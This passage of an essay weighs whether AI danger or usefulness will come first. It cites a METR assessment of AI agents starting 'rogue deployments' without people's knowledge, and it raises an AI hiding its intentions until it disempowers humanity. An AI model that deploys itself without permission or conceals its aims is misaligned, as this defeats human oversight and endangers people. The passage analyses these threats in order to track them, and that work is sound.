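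Researchers can find out whether danger or usefulness comes first by tracking both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. In February and March 2026, agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected agents to find that considerably easier within months. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research that satisfies experts. If agents become able to sustain a rogue deployment while reviewers are still rejecting their research, danger is probably coming first. If their research becomes good while rogue deployments remain easy to stop, the original view looks much more plausible.

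The same research tests and the speed of progress inside AI companies both help show whether institutions and human judgement set the pace. If Anthropic doubled its AI labour several times and its models still improved at only about twice the old rate, something other than AI labour would be limiting progress. Continued acceleration would be evidence against slow change inside the company, but it would provide little evidence about hospitals or governments. People would have to measure how quickly those organisations changed the way they worked.

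Some of this evidence would arrive too late to use. The clearest proof that AI can disempower humanity before it is useful would be an AI doing so, and an AI that hid its intentions successfully might leave no evidence until it acted. Test results from weaker models are less conclusive, but companies and governments can see them in time to change their plans.
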